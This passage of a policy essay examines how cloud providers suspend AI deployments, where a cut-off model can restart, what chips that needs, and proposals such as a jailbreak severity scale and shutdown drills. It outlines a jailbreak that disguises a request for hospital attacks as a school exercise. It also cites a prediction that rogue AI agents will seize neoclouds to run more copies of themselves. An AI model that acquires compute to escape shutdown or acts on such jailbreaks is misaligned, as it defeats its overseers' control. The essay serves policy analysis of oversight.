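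The government may also have asked for the information, as Politico's source said. According to a source close to Anthropic, the company had told the government about the planned launch several times, which would have given officials time to arrange tests. But Nolan reported that it was unclear whether Amazon had tested the model at the White House's request. If it had, the case would show that Amazon cooperates with a powerful customer and regulator, but it would be little evidence of what Amazon would do unprompted.

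Competition is the least convincing explanation. Amazon sells its own Nova models and has billions invested in OpenAI, so it could gain if customers left Anthropic. But its stake in Anthropic was probably worth more than $100 billion, and Amazon lost Fable 5 from its own marketplace. Risking that stake for a few weeks' extra Nova sales would make little sense.

Amazon may also have wanted to protect itself. If criminals had used Fable 5 on Bedrock to break into a bank, people would have asked what Amazon knew and when. Reporting the flaw gave Amazon a good answer and kept it on good terms with an administration that had already fallen out with Anthropic. Someone familiar with the matter told Axios that, after the shutdown, "companies will not screw with the White House".

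Several of these motives could have operated together, and the public evidence can't separate them. Amazon reported the flaw but does not appear to have restricted the model on Bedrock until Anthropic asked. Reporting was much easier than restricting the model, because Amazon didn't have to break a contract or defend a decision to its customers, and the government took responsibility for the result. This is therefore good evidence that a host will report on a developer it partly owns, but not that it will cut off that developer's service.

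| Case | Trigger | Delay | What the host cut on its own initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parler on AWS, 2021 | Posts inciting violence, after the attack on the Capitol | Four days after the attack | The whole account |
| Unit 8200 on Azure, 2025 | Press reports and employee protests | 50 days after the report | Some storage and AI services |
| Grok on Microsoft's marketplace, 2026 | Sexualised images made on X | No known action | Nothing, as far as is known |
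| Fable 5 on Bedrock, 2026 | Amazon's own tests | Reported to the government two days after launch | Nothing, as far as is known |
| Railway on Google Cloud, 2026 | An automated system | No warning, according to Railway | The whole account, by mistake |

The hosts closed whole accounts only for Parler and Railway, which were tiny customers compared with OpenAI or Anthropic. This is what we would see if money made hosts cautious, but the cases also differ in other ways. Parler's offending posts were public, so AWS could read them without opening private files, whereas Microsoft had promised not to look at the Israeli ministry's data. The public record also omits private warnings that persuaded customers to fix a problem, and hosts would be especially likely to give such warnings to large customers.

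### Who should decide which AI may run?

Some people worry more that hosts will act too readily. A few companies own most of the data centres that can run the largest models, so if they agreed that a model was unacceptable, its developer might have nowhere to run it. They could make that decision under contracts they wrote themselves, without a judge or any public explanation. Because these companies also invest in AI developers and compete with them, even a fair decision would be hard to trust.

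A government could also use cloud providers to do what it can't legally do itself. Officials who have no power to ban a model can call a provider that depends on government contracts and suggest that it reconsider serving the customer running the model. AWS's standard contract might allow AWS to comply immediately.

After the Fable 5 shutdown, several European politicians made a similar argument about depending on foreign technology. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that AI is now as essential as electricity, and that people who control infrastructure can unplug others from it. He was talking about the US government, but a hospital would be in the same position if Amazon or Microsoft decided on its own to cut it off.

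One reply is that providers can't avoid deciding. They already choose which models to sell and which customers to accept, and leaving a dangerous model running is also a choice that harms people. This argument is persuasive when the harm is severe and obvious. Few people would want AWS to wait for a court while a customer's AI agent was breaking into hospital computer systems. The argument is much less persuasive for a model that gives one-sided but lawful political answers, because reasonable people disagree about whether that is harmful.

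Another reply is that customers can go elsewhere, so a single provider's refusal is closer to a shop declining to stock a product than to a ban. Parler found a new host within about six weeks, and Anthropic already uses several hosts. But dangerous customers can move too, which undermines the case for relying on hosts to stop them. Hosts can stop a model completely only when there are few alternatives, which is also when their mistakes do the most damage.

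Heim and colleagues expected a regulator to decide when providers should cut off computing power. This would remove much of the suspicion that a host was protecting its own business, and a host that wanted to act against a valuable customer could point to a legal duty. But a regulator can be politically motivated. The June directive came from a government already in a dispute with Anthropic, and Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could make AI companies less open with officials about their models.

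## Where can a suspended deployment go next?

A suspended deployment can restart elsewhere, which is called displacement, if someone has the model's weights and can get enough chips. One copy of a very large model can run on 16 chips, which a customer can rent from many companies. A service with a billion users needs hundreds of thousands, which only a few companies have. A cutoff is therefore most effective against harms that depend on serving a huge number of people, and does little to stop one criminal with a downloaded model.

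### Who owns the chips

The best public estimates of who owns the world's AI chips come from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Because chips differ in speed, its *AI Chip Owners* converts chip counts into H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers with that of Nvidia's H100. One Google TPUv7 chip, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Probably only 12 to 16 million were running, because chips take time to install. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024. Meta has no cloud business, so a suspended customer could not rent Meta's chips.

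For China, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up legal imports, smuggled chips and Chinese-made ones.

| Owner | Millions of H100-equivalents, around the end of 2025 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Five largest American hyperscalers | 14.2 | 71% |
| – of which Google | 5 | 25% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 | 3% |
| Owners in China | 1.8 | 9% |
| Everyone else, including neoclouds | 3.4 | 17% |

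The last row is the remainder after subtracting the others. It is very rough because it combines estimates from two organisations that count smuggled chips differently. The world's total also tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026, so the shares are more useful now than the totals.

Most leading developers don't own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.19 million, nearly all of them rented. SpaceXAI owned most of the chips it used.

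### Where the chips are

In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large GPU clusters that Epoch AI tracks, and China had 15%. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, a study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins at the University of Oxford, mapped where customers could rent AI chips from big public clouds. It counted 187 cloud regions, or groups of linked data centres, as of October 2023. GPUs were available in 101 of them, spread over 30 countries. China had more of these than the United States (27 against 22), but eight of the nine regions with H100s, then the best chip, were American.

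A later Oxford census covered nine providers, up from six. It found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, including 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the EU, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Brazil was the only one of those countries in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa. Nine of the 33 countries had only chips suited to running models rather than training them, which is enough to host a displaced deployment.

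The Decoder reported that American companies operated 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. A customer that leaves an American host for a data centre in another country may therefore still have an American host.

The census is seriously limited because it counts a region with a few dozen chips the same as one with 100,000, and the providers treat the real numbers as highly confidential. The OECD now collects similar data automatically, but its data has the same limitation.

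### Closed and open weights

With a closed model such as Claude, only the developer and the hosts that run it have the weights, so a customer suspended from Bedrock can't take the model with it. The customer might order Claude through another marketplace, but Anthropic could refuse it wherever Anthropic runs the service. If Anthropic withdraws a model altogether, as it did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, customers can't run it anywhere unless someone steals the weights.

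The position is different if a host suspends the developer. Anthropic would still have its weights and could take them to another host.

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model in this way, because anyone may already have a copy. If the company had built its faulty medical model on an open-weight one, it could download the original again. It might lose its fine-tuned version if the only copy was on the host's machines, but a careful company would have kept a backup.

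Copying the weights causes little delay. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up about one terabyte at 8 bits each. A connection of one gigabit per second can move that in about two hours and 13 minutes, and a connection of ten gigabits per second can move it in about 13 minutes.

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If that gap holds, withdrawing a closed model because of a dangerous ability may keep the ability out of reach for only a few months. The lag for a particular skill, such as hacking, could be longer or shorter than this average.

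### How many chips does a deployment need?

Suppose someone wants to run a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter. The weights fill 1,000 gigabytes of memory. Many H100 and A100 chips have 80 gigabytes each, and AMD's MI300X has 192, the figure listed in Unit Price Index's *Cloud GPU Rental* (2026). The smallest number of chips that can hold the weights is therefore:

- 1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5, so 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each
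- 1,000 ÷ 192 = 5.2, so six MI300X chips

The chips also need memory for the conversations they are processing, and they usually come in servers of eight, so in practice one copy would take 16 H100s (two servers) or eight MI300Xs (one server). An index of actual neocloud rentals put the H100 at $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, 16 H100s cost about $44 an hour, or $1,050 a day.

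The number of chips needed to serve a million daily users is harder to estimate because it depends on what they ask for. OpenAI's chip use gives a rough guide. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI used about half of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents to serve around one billion users, and the rest for research and training. That is about 870,000 chips for a billion users, or 870 per million.

Epoch AI doesn't say how many of those users were active on a given day. If a third were, OpenAI needed about 2,600 chips per million daily users. At 16 chips per copy, 870 to 2,600 chips could hold 54 to 163 copies of the trillion-parameter model.

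This estimate could easily be off by a factor of several. OpenAI runs models of many sizes, and a coding agent that works all day uses far more computing power than a request for a recipe. Epoch AI's total also leaves out the machines Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers. But even if a million daily users needed ten times as many chips as estimated, they would use only about 0.2% of the chips running at the end of 2025.

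### Another hyperscaler

A customer that needs 16 chips can apply to another hyperscaler for an account and a quota. The new host probably won't know about the suspension, because hosts don't routinely share lists of banned customers.

A frontier developer would find it much harder to move. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s at one Amazon campus in Indiana, roughly two-fifths of all the computing power it used. If Amazon had cut it off, Anthropic would have had to replace that campus and everything else it rented from Amazon. SpaceX's whole Colossus 1 data centre, which Anthropic has since rented, holds the equivalent of only about 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 and part of its successor, Colossus 2, cost up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on computing in all of 2025.

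No hyperscaler is likely to have half a million idle chips. GPU rental prices rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, and Epoch AI found that demand for tokens (fragments of text) was growing much faster than supply. Another host would have to take chips from its existing customers or build new data centres. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years. Even at that unusually fast pace, a company that has just lost its service would face a long wait.

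The developer might also have to adapt its software, since Amazon and Google rely heavily on chips of their own design. This would be less of a problem for Anthropic, which already uses both companies' chips as well as Nvidia's.

A second hyperscaler would know why a famous developer had lost its host. It might refuse to take on the same risk, or it might take the developer on to win one of the industry's largest customers.

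### A neocloud

Neoclouds are short of chips too. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), a review of companies that rent out GPUs, said in September that GPU supply had "gone to zero". That must be an exaggeration for small customers, because EconoTimes reported the following month that 34 providers were advertising 36 H100 offers, at a median price of $3.53 an hour. Someone looking for 16 chips could probably find them within a day or two, and some smaller providers ask few questions about who is renting.

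A company that needs 2,600 chips at short notice might have to wait or divide its service between several neoclouds. At $2.74 an hour each, the chips would cost about $171,000 a day, or $62 million a year. A successful business could pay that, but few criminals could. Newer chips do more work but cost more: the implied price of a B200 was $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

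An AI agent might also try to obtain computing power for itself. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted in September that rogue agents will try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves. He was responding to an early account of how Nanos and colleagues had probed neoclouds' security. His post is a warning about weak defences, not evidence that a model can get past them and keep itself running.

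### A peer-to-peer chip market

On peer-to-peer chip markets, such as Vast.ai and Runpod's Community Cloud, people rent out their own computers to strangers. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, which compares more than 35 providers, has listed an H100 for about 16 cents an hour and an RTX 4090, a chip made for video games, for six cents. These are the cheapest offers on the site, and some cheap rentals let the owner take the machine back at any time, so these prices are a poor guide to the cost of a reliable service.

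This kind of market suits models that fit on one chip, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The trillion-parameter model is much less practical to run this way, because its 16 chips have to exchange data constantly and an ordinary internet connection between two homes is far too slow for that. A customer would have to find an owner with two linked servers.

The owner may also be able to read whatever is on the machine. A developer with secret weights would not accept that, but someone running a downloaded model might not care. Harmful deployments could be hard to find here, since the website arranges the rental without owning the machine and the owner may not know what the customer is doing.

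### A foreign cloud

A suspension by an American host doesn't bind Alibaba or Huawei. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese organisations can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about one million of them outside China. The true total could be between 1.8 and 4.8 million, mainly because nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies rent abroad or smuggle in.

These totals probably understate how many models China can run. Chinese customers legally bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which ChinaTalk counts as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because they calculate slowly. But the H20 moves data to and from memory very quickly, which matters a great deal when a model is answering questions. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for that purpose.

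Individual Chinese sites are small by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, which it puts at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Horinger therefore has around 78,000, which could still support 30 services with a million daily users each, even if each service needed 2,600 chips.

A Western company may find it easier to move its deployment to Southeast Asia. One of the world's five largest AI data centres by power is in Johor Bahru, Malaysia. Stan reported that data centre operators in Asia have been courting American customers instead of Chinese ones since November 2026, when the US government restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent chips abroad. A suspended company with enough money might find chips there sooner than at home. But the operators need American permission or goodwill to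 get more Nvidia chips, so they have a reason to turn away a customer that the US government objects to.

A model that only the United States wants stopped could move to European sovereign clouds, which are meant to withstand foreign orders. These clouds would have only a small part of the computing capacity that a frontier developer uses.

Moving abroad can also create legal problems. For example, privacy law might forbid the medical company from sending patients' records to another country. This would deter an honest company more than a dishonest one.

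### Machines the operator owns

A company that owns its machines has no host that could suspend its deployment. SpaceXAI, for example, owns Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre by computing power. A government or court that wanted to stop a model there would have to act against SpaceXAI, or perhaps against its electricity supply.

Very few companies can build on that scale, and installing chips takes time even when a building is ready. The neocloud CoreWeave disclosed in May 2025 that it needed about three months after chips arrived to start earning money from them. By the end of the year, it had cut this to weeks.

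But a small company can keep two servers in an office with a strong enough power supply, and a person who expects to be suspended can buy them in advance and lose almost no time. Export controls make it harder for some buyers to get the best chips, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025. If governments can't keep that many chips out of a country they have singled out, they are unlikely to stop one determined buyer from getting the 16 chips in two servers.

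### Which harms can a cutoff stop?

The table applies the October price of $2.74 an hour to deployments of four sizes. The recovery times are rough judgements for an operator who has the weights and enough money but uses only one host.

| Deployment | Chips | Rent per hour | What happens after one host cuts it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of gpt-oss-120b | 1 | $2.74 | It returns within hours on another rented or owned machine |
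| One copy of a trillion-parameter model | 16 | $44 | It returns within a few days |
| A service with a million daily users | 870–2,600 | $2,400–$7,100 | It returns after days or weeks, perhaps with fewer users |
| A service with a billion users | 870,000 | $2.4 million | It runs at much reduced capacity for months or longer |

A cutoff is most effective against a harm that grows with the number of users. If a chatbot with a billion users were cut off because it had begun to encourage people to hurt themselves, its operator could not quickly replace 870,000 chips. Only two of the data centres Epoch AI tracks have that many. A developer with several hosts could keep some of the service running if only one cut it off, so the hosts would have to act together to stop most of it.

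Suspending a service with a million users may be useful mainly for the delay it causes. A company that floods an election campaign with misleading messages might lose the last two weeks before the vote, which could be enough to defeat its purpose. The medical company would probably return soon, but a week offline would spare its patients a week of wrong doses and give clinics time to ask what had happened. Even if all five hyperscalers agreed to refuse such a service, they could not keep it offline permanently, because other owners outside China had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents, more than a thousand times what it needs.

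A cutoff is least effective when a single copy of the model is enough to do the damage. By the OpenAI comparison, one copy of the trillion-parameter model could serve between 6,000 and 18,500 ordinary users a day, so it could do a lot of work for one criminal. Suspending an attacker who is using it to break into hospitals would interrupt the attack and might give the hospitals a few hours to fix the vulnerabilities in their systems. To stop the attacker for good, someone would have to arrest them or seize the machines.

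## What would make a cutoff faster and more dependable?

Officials and Anthropic spent much of 12 June 2026 arguing about whether a flaw in Claude Fable 5 was serious enough to withdraw the model. Various proposals would shorten such arguments, make a mistaken shutdown less damaging, or make it harder for a suspended customer to start again elsewhere, but few are in use for AI.

| Proposal | Problem it addresses | Status in early December 2026 |
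|---|---|---|
| A severity scale for jailbreaks | Companies and governments disagree about how serious a flaw is | Drafts only |
| Copyright notices against malicious servers | Lawsuits take months | In use at Microsoft, against malware |
| Legal protection for good-faith suspensions | A host may fear being sued | In force for copyright takedowns, but apparently not for AI shutdowns |
| Graduated action with a quick appeal | Suspensions hurt innocent customers | Hosts do parts of it, and appeals can be slow |
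| Warnings between providers | A suspended customer can go to another host | Six companies share threat information, but apparently no list of suspended customers |
| Rehearsed shutdowns | Nobody knows how long a shutdown takes | Proposed in Britain |
| Fallback service for essential users | Hospitals lose tools they rely on | Left mostly to customers |

### A shared scale for jailbreaks

When Fable 5 was about to return, Anthropic announced that it was drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Developers had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had none for deciding when to act. In early July, Anthropic published a draft called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level represents a problem several times more serious than the level below. Assessors score a jailbreak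 on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

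The total gives a provisional level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed an unknown flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to fix it.

Suppose a researcher finds that a model will write attacks on hospital appointment systems if she disguises her request as a school exercise. The scores below are illustrative and use an assumed scale of 0 to 4 for every criterion, the same scale used for capability gain.

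| Criterion | What the researcher found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacks save experts time, but many fail and an expert has to pick out the good ones | 2 |
| Breadth | The technique works on one common type of flaw | 1 |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works within two or three tries | 3 |
| Discoverability | She has told only the developer | 0 |

The total is 6 out of 16. If someone posted the technique online, discoverability would rise to 4 and the total to 10, even though the model would be the same. If a cheap public model could already write the same attacks, capability gain would be 0. The assessors would then stop and rate the finding CJS-0, no matter how easy the technique was.

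Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else knew about it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score nothing for capability gain today, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

The jailbreak that led to the June shutdown would probably also have scored at or near zero, since all the other models Anthropic tested could do the same things. That score would suit Anthropic, and officials may distrust a scale that gives such a low rating to what they treated as an emergency. But anyone with access to those models can repeat the comparison.

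Anthropic and its partners took about two weeks to review Amazon's report, but an official who hears of a jailbreak on a Thursday night needs at least a rough score by morning. Anthropic is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. It promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers are using to devastate a power grid. It does not say at what level a developer or host should withdraw the model, so two companies could agree on a score and still disagree about whether to shut the model down. The scale also covers only jailbreaks used for hacking, so it would not apply to the faulty medical model, which recommends dangerous doses without being jailbroken.

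Since July, researchers have been able to report Fable 5 jailbreaks to Anthropic without signing a confidentiality agreement, and to warn other affected developers. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* welcomes this but notes that the programme is unpaid and limited to hacking, and that most laboratories exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

In November, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, took up the idea and proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS, the standard scale for software flaws. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the system grades a jailbreak's capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These closely resemble three of Anthropic's criteria. No government or host appears to have promised to act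 on a score from either scale.

### Takedowns without a lawsuit

Microsoft took almost five months to sue the Storm-2139 group after discovering that the group was misusing stolen keys. The company now has a quicker method for malware, called Statutory Automated Disruption. Richard Boscovich, a lawyer in its Digital Crimes Unit, said in an interview with Microsoft that malicious programs very often use Microsoft's application programming interfaces (APIs), the code through which programs communicate with its software. Microsoft's terms forbid this use. Its investigators take a malicious program apart, look for the APIs and identify the servers that control the program. Microsoft then sends the company hosting those servers a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the US law that film studios use against pirated films. Hosts comply quickly because the penalties for ignoring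 a valid notice can be high.

The legal basis is less secure than Boscovich suggests. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), which he credits with establishing that APIs can be copyrighted, the Supreme Court only assumed this for the sake of argument and ruled for Google because its copying was fair use. An appeals court had ruled in 2014 that Oracle's APIs were protected. Few criminals are likely to dispute the point, because they would have to identify themselves.

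Microsoft does not appear to have published how many notices it sends or how fast hosts respond. The figures it does give come from court-approved operations, whose results it then feeds into the automated programme. In 2025, Microsoft and its partners seized about 2,300 web addresses used by Lumma, a password-stealing program that had infected more than 394,000 Windows computers in about two months. Microsoft then added Lumma to the automated programme to stop the criminals from rebuilding it.

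In June 2026, Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* reported that the company had disrupted more than 200 servers controlling two other malicious programs, Amadey and StealC, and had cut the criminals off from more than 18,000 victims' computers. But Microsoft had linked the two programs to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May alone.

Microsoft also has a faster way to use the courts. In cases against hackers working for governments, it asks the judge to appoint a monitor who stays on after the case closes. When the hackers register a new web address that meets criteria set in advance, Microsoft can get a telephone hearing within 24 to 48 hours and have the address taken down, without applying for another court order.

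Copyright notices would stop few harmful AI models. Someone who runs OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a rented machine may not be using anything Microsoft owns, and OpenAI released the model under a licence that lets people copy and change it freely. The DMCA also doesn't bind hosts in other countries, where Microsoft relies on similar laws and on security companies whose contracts treat copyright violations as a breach. A similar process could still be useful for AI if lawmakers let victims or regulators send notices based on harm instead of copyright.

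### Protection for hosts that act in good faith

The DMCA also generally protects a host from lawsuits by customers whose material it removes in good faith after a notice. The customer can object by sending a counter-notice, and the host then normally restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner goes to court. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim may have to pay damages.

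A similar law for AI would do little for AWS when it suspends an ordinary customer, because its standard contract already excludes most damages. It would matter much more for contracts like CoreWeave's with OpenAI, which forbids suspension for misuse. A law could override such a clause when the host reasonably believed people were in immediate danger. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act already protects online services that restrict objectionable material in good faith, but Congress had things like offensive posts in mind, and the section probably would not cover switching off a developer's chips.

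Wrongly suspended customers would lose much of their chance of compensation. A host could also abuse the protection to withdraw a competitor's model. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by protecting only short suspensions, perhaps of three days, and requiring the host to send its evidence to a regulator at once. A host that continued the suspension beyond that period without the regulator's approval would again be liable under its contract. Even then, the law would permit a host to act but not require it to, so a host reluctant to lose a large customer could still do nothing.

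### Smaller steps and quicker appeals

A host could start with a narrow action, such as revoking one key, and suspend the project or the account only if the abuse continued. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* suggests similar graduated penalties for communities that share computers. Finding the right key or machine takes time, and an abuser may use that time to move elsewhere. It would therefore make sense for the host to choose its first step based on the likely harm. A customer whose agent is breaking into hospital computers should lose its network connection immediately, while a dentist's account with odd traffic at night might only need a phone call.

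A host could decide appeals much faster than Google, which can take up to three weeks. Microsoft's court monitors show that an outsider who already knows the rules can decide a case in a day or two, and a host could keep a similar reviewer on call. A faster appeal would have helped customers like the study app's owner, who waited more than a week.

Restoring the account faster would not have helped Railway much, because most of its outage came after Google had restored the account. For a customer with millions of users, a person needs to check an automated suspension before it takes effect.

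Reviewing appeals takes a lot of staff time. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025, and very few succeeded. At half an hour each, reviewing them would have taken about 27 full-time staff those six months. A host could reserve the fastest reviews for customers that many other people depend on, though small businesses would understandably resent waiting longer.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires only online platforms, such as social networks, to offer a complaints system. Extending that duty to cloud providers would give European customers a right to appeal that doesn't depend on their contract.

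### Warnings between providers

In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. "Threats" can include potential attackers, so one company could in principle warn the others about a hacker. The Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) reports that members had shared collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and safety methods.

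This falls well short of a shared list of suspended customers. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the purposes for which members may use what they learn, such as detecting threats and improving safeguards, but refusing a customer is not among them. The agreement also covers only the gravest risks of advanced AI, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, so nobody could use it to warn others about the medical company. The forum plans to include more companies, starting with other frontier developers, but a suspended customer is more likely to turn to a neocloud, and no firm that is mainly a neocloud belongs to the forum.

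Hosts exchange information about ordinary criminals. Cawley reported that Microsoft and Google relied on shared signals when they acted together in September 2026 against a marketplace selling virtual machines.

Competition law makes it risky for cloud providers to coordinate a cutoff. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed not to serve a company, a court might treat it as an illegal boycott, especially if the company competed with them. The risk is lower if they share only facts and each decides for itself what to do. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 let companies exchange signs of a cyberattack without breaching antitrust law, but it was of little use against other harms and was due to expire in September 2025 unless Congress renewed it. The Frontier Model Forum wants clearer legal protection, because companies stop sharing information when they fear penalties or lawsuits.

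Privacy law is another obstacle because a useful warning would probably name the account's owners. The same companies must remove personal information that isn't directly related to a threat before they share anything under the 2015 act. A false warning could also do damage. If Google had told AWS that Railway was an abuser, Railway might have lost its services on both clouds before anyone discovered the mistake.

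Sending two warnings would be a better compromise than waiting until the customer has lost an appeal, because someone who needs only 16 chips can be running again within days. The first warning would go out immediately, give no details of the customer's data, and prompt other hosts only to check a new applicant more carefully. The second would follow a failed appeal, include the reasons, and expire after a fixed time. Other hosts could then refuse the customer on stronger evidence.

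### Rehearsing a shutdown

The last-resort clause that Alex Sobel proposed in the British Parliament would require data centres to hold regular shutdown exercises. The Frontier Model Forum expects companies that have tested their emergency escalation procedures to respond better than those that improvise.

A marketplace could rehearse a shutdown with a harmless model that no customer uses. Staff would put copies in several regions, add a fine-tuned version and give an agent an open connection to another machine. Someone would then order the shutdown at night, while a script like Simon Willison's kept sending requests until every copy stopped responding. The rehearsal would measure the time spent deciding separately from the time spent on engineering, a breakdown missing from the public record of the Fable 5 withdrawal. It should also include the restart, because that took Railway longest.

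Such a drill would mostly take staff time. Sobel's clause would cost more, because data centres would also have to install any equipment a shutdown needs. An intruder who learned to trigger that equipment could take down everything in the building. Requiring two people to approve a shutdown would reduce this risk but add a short delay.

### Keeping hospitals running

The software firm that helps doctors write notes could protect them from a cutoff by arranging a backup model from a different developer and host. A second Claude model would have been enough in June, when Anthropic's older models stayed available, but not if a host had closed Anthropic's whole account. The firm would have to pay for a second contract and test the backup on the same kinds of notes. It should also tell doctors when the program switches models, because the backup may make different mistakes.

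The law already requires some of this planning. US health privacy rules require hospitals, and the suppliers that handle their patients' records, to plan for losing their computer systems. EU law requires banks to plan how they would leave an important technology supplier. Neither specifically requires a second AI model.

Another option is to let hospitals keep a suspended model for longer than everyone else. That would be dangerous if the model itself were giving patients the wrong doses, in which case clinics should lose access first. It makes much more sense when the danger comes from other users. The US government took a similar approach when it let named organisations use Claude Mythos 5 again. If officials had already had a list of hospitals and other essential users, they could have exempted them from the Fable 5 order on the first evening, provided Anthropic and its hosts could restrict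 the model to those accounts.
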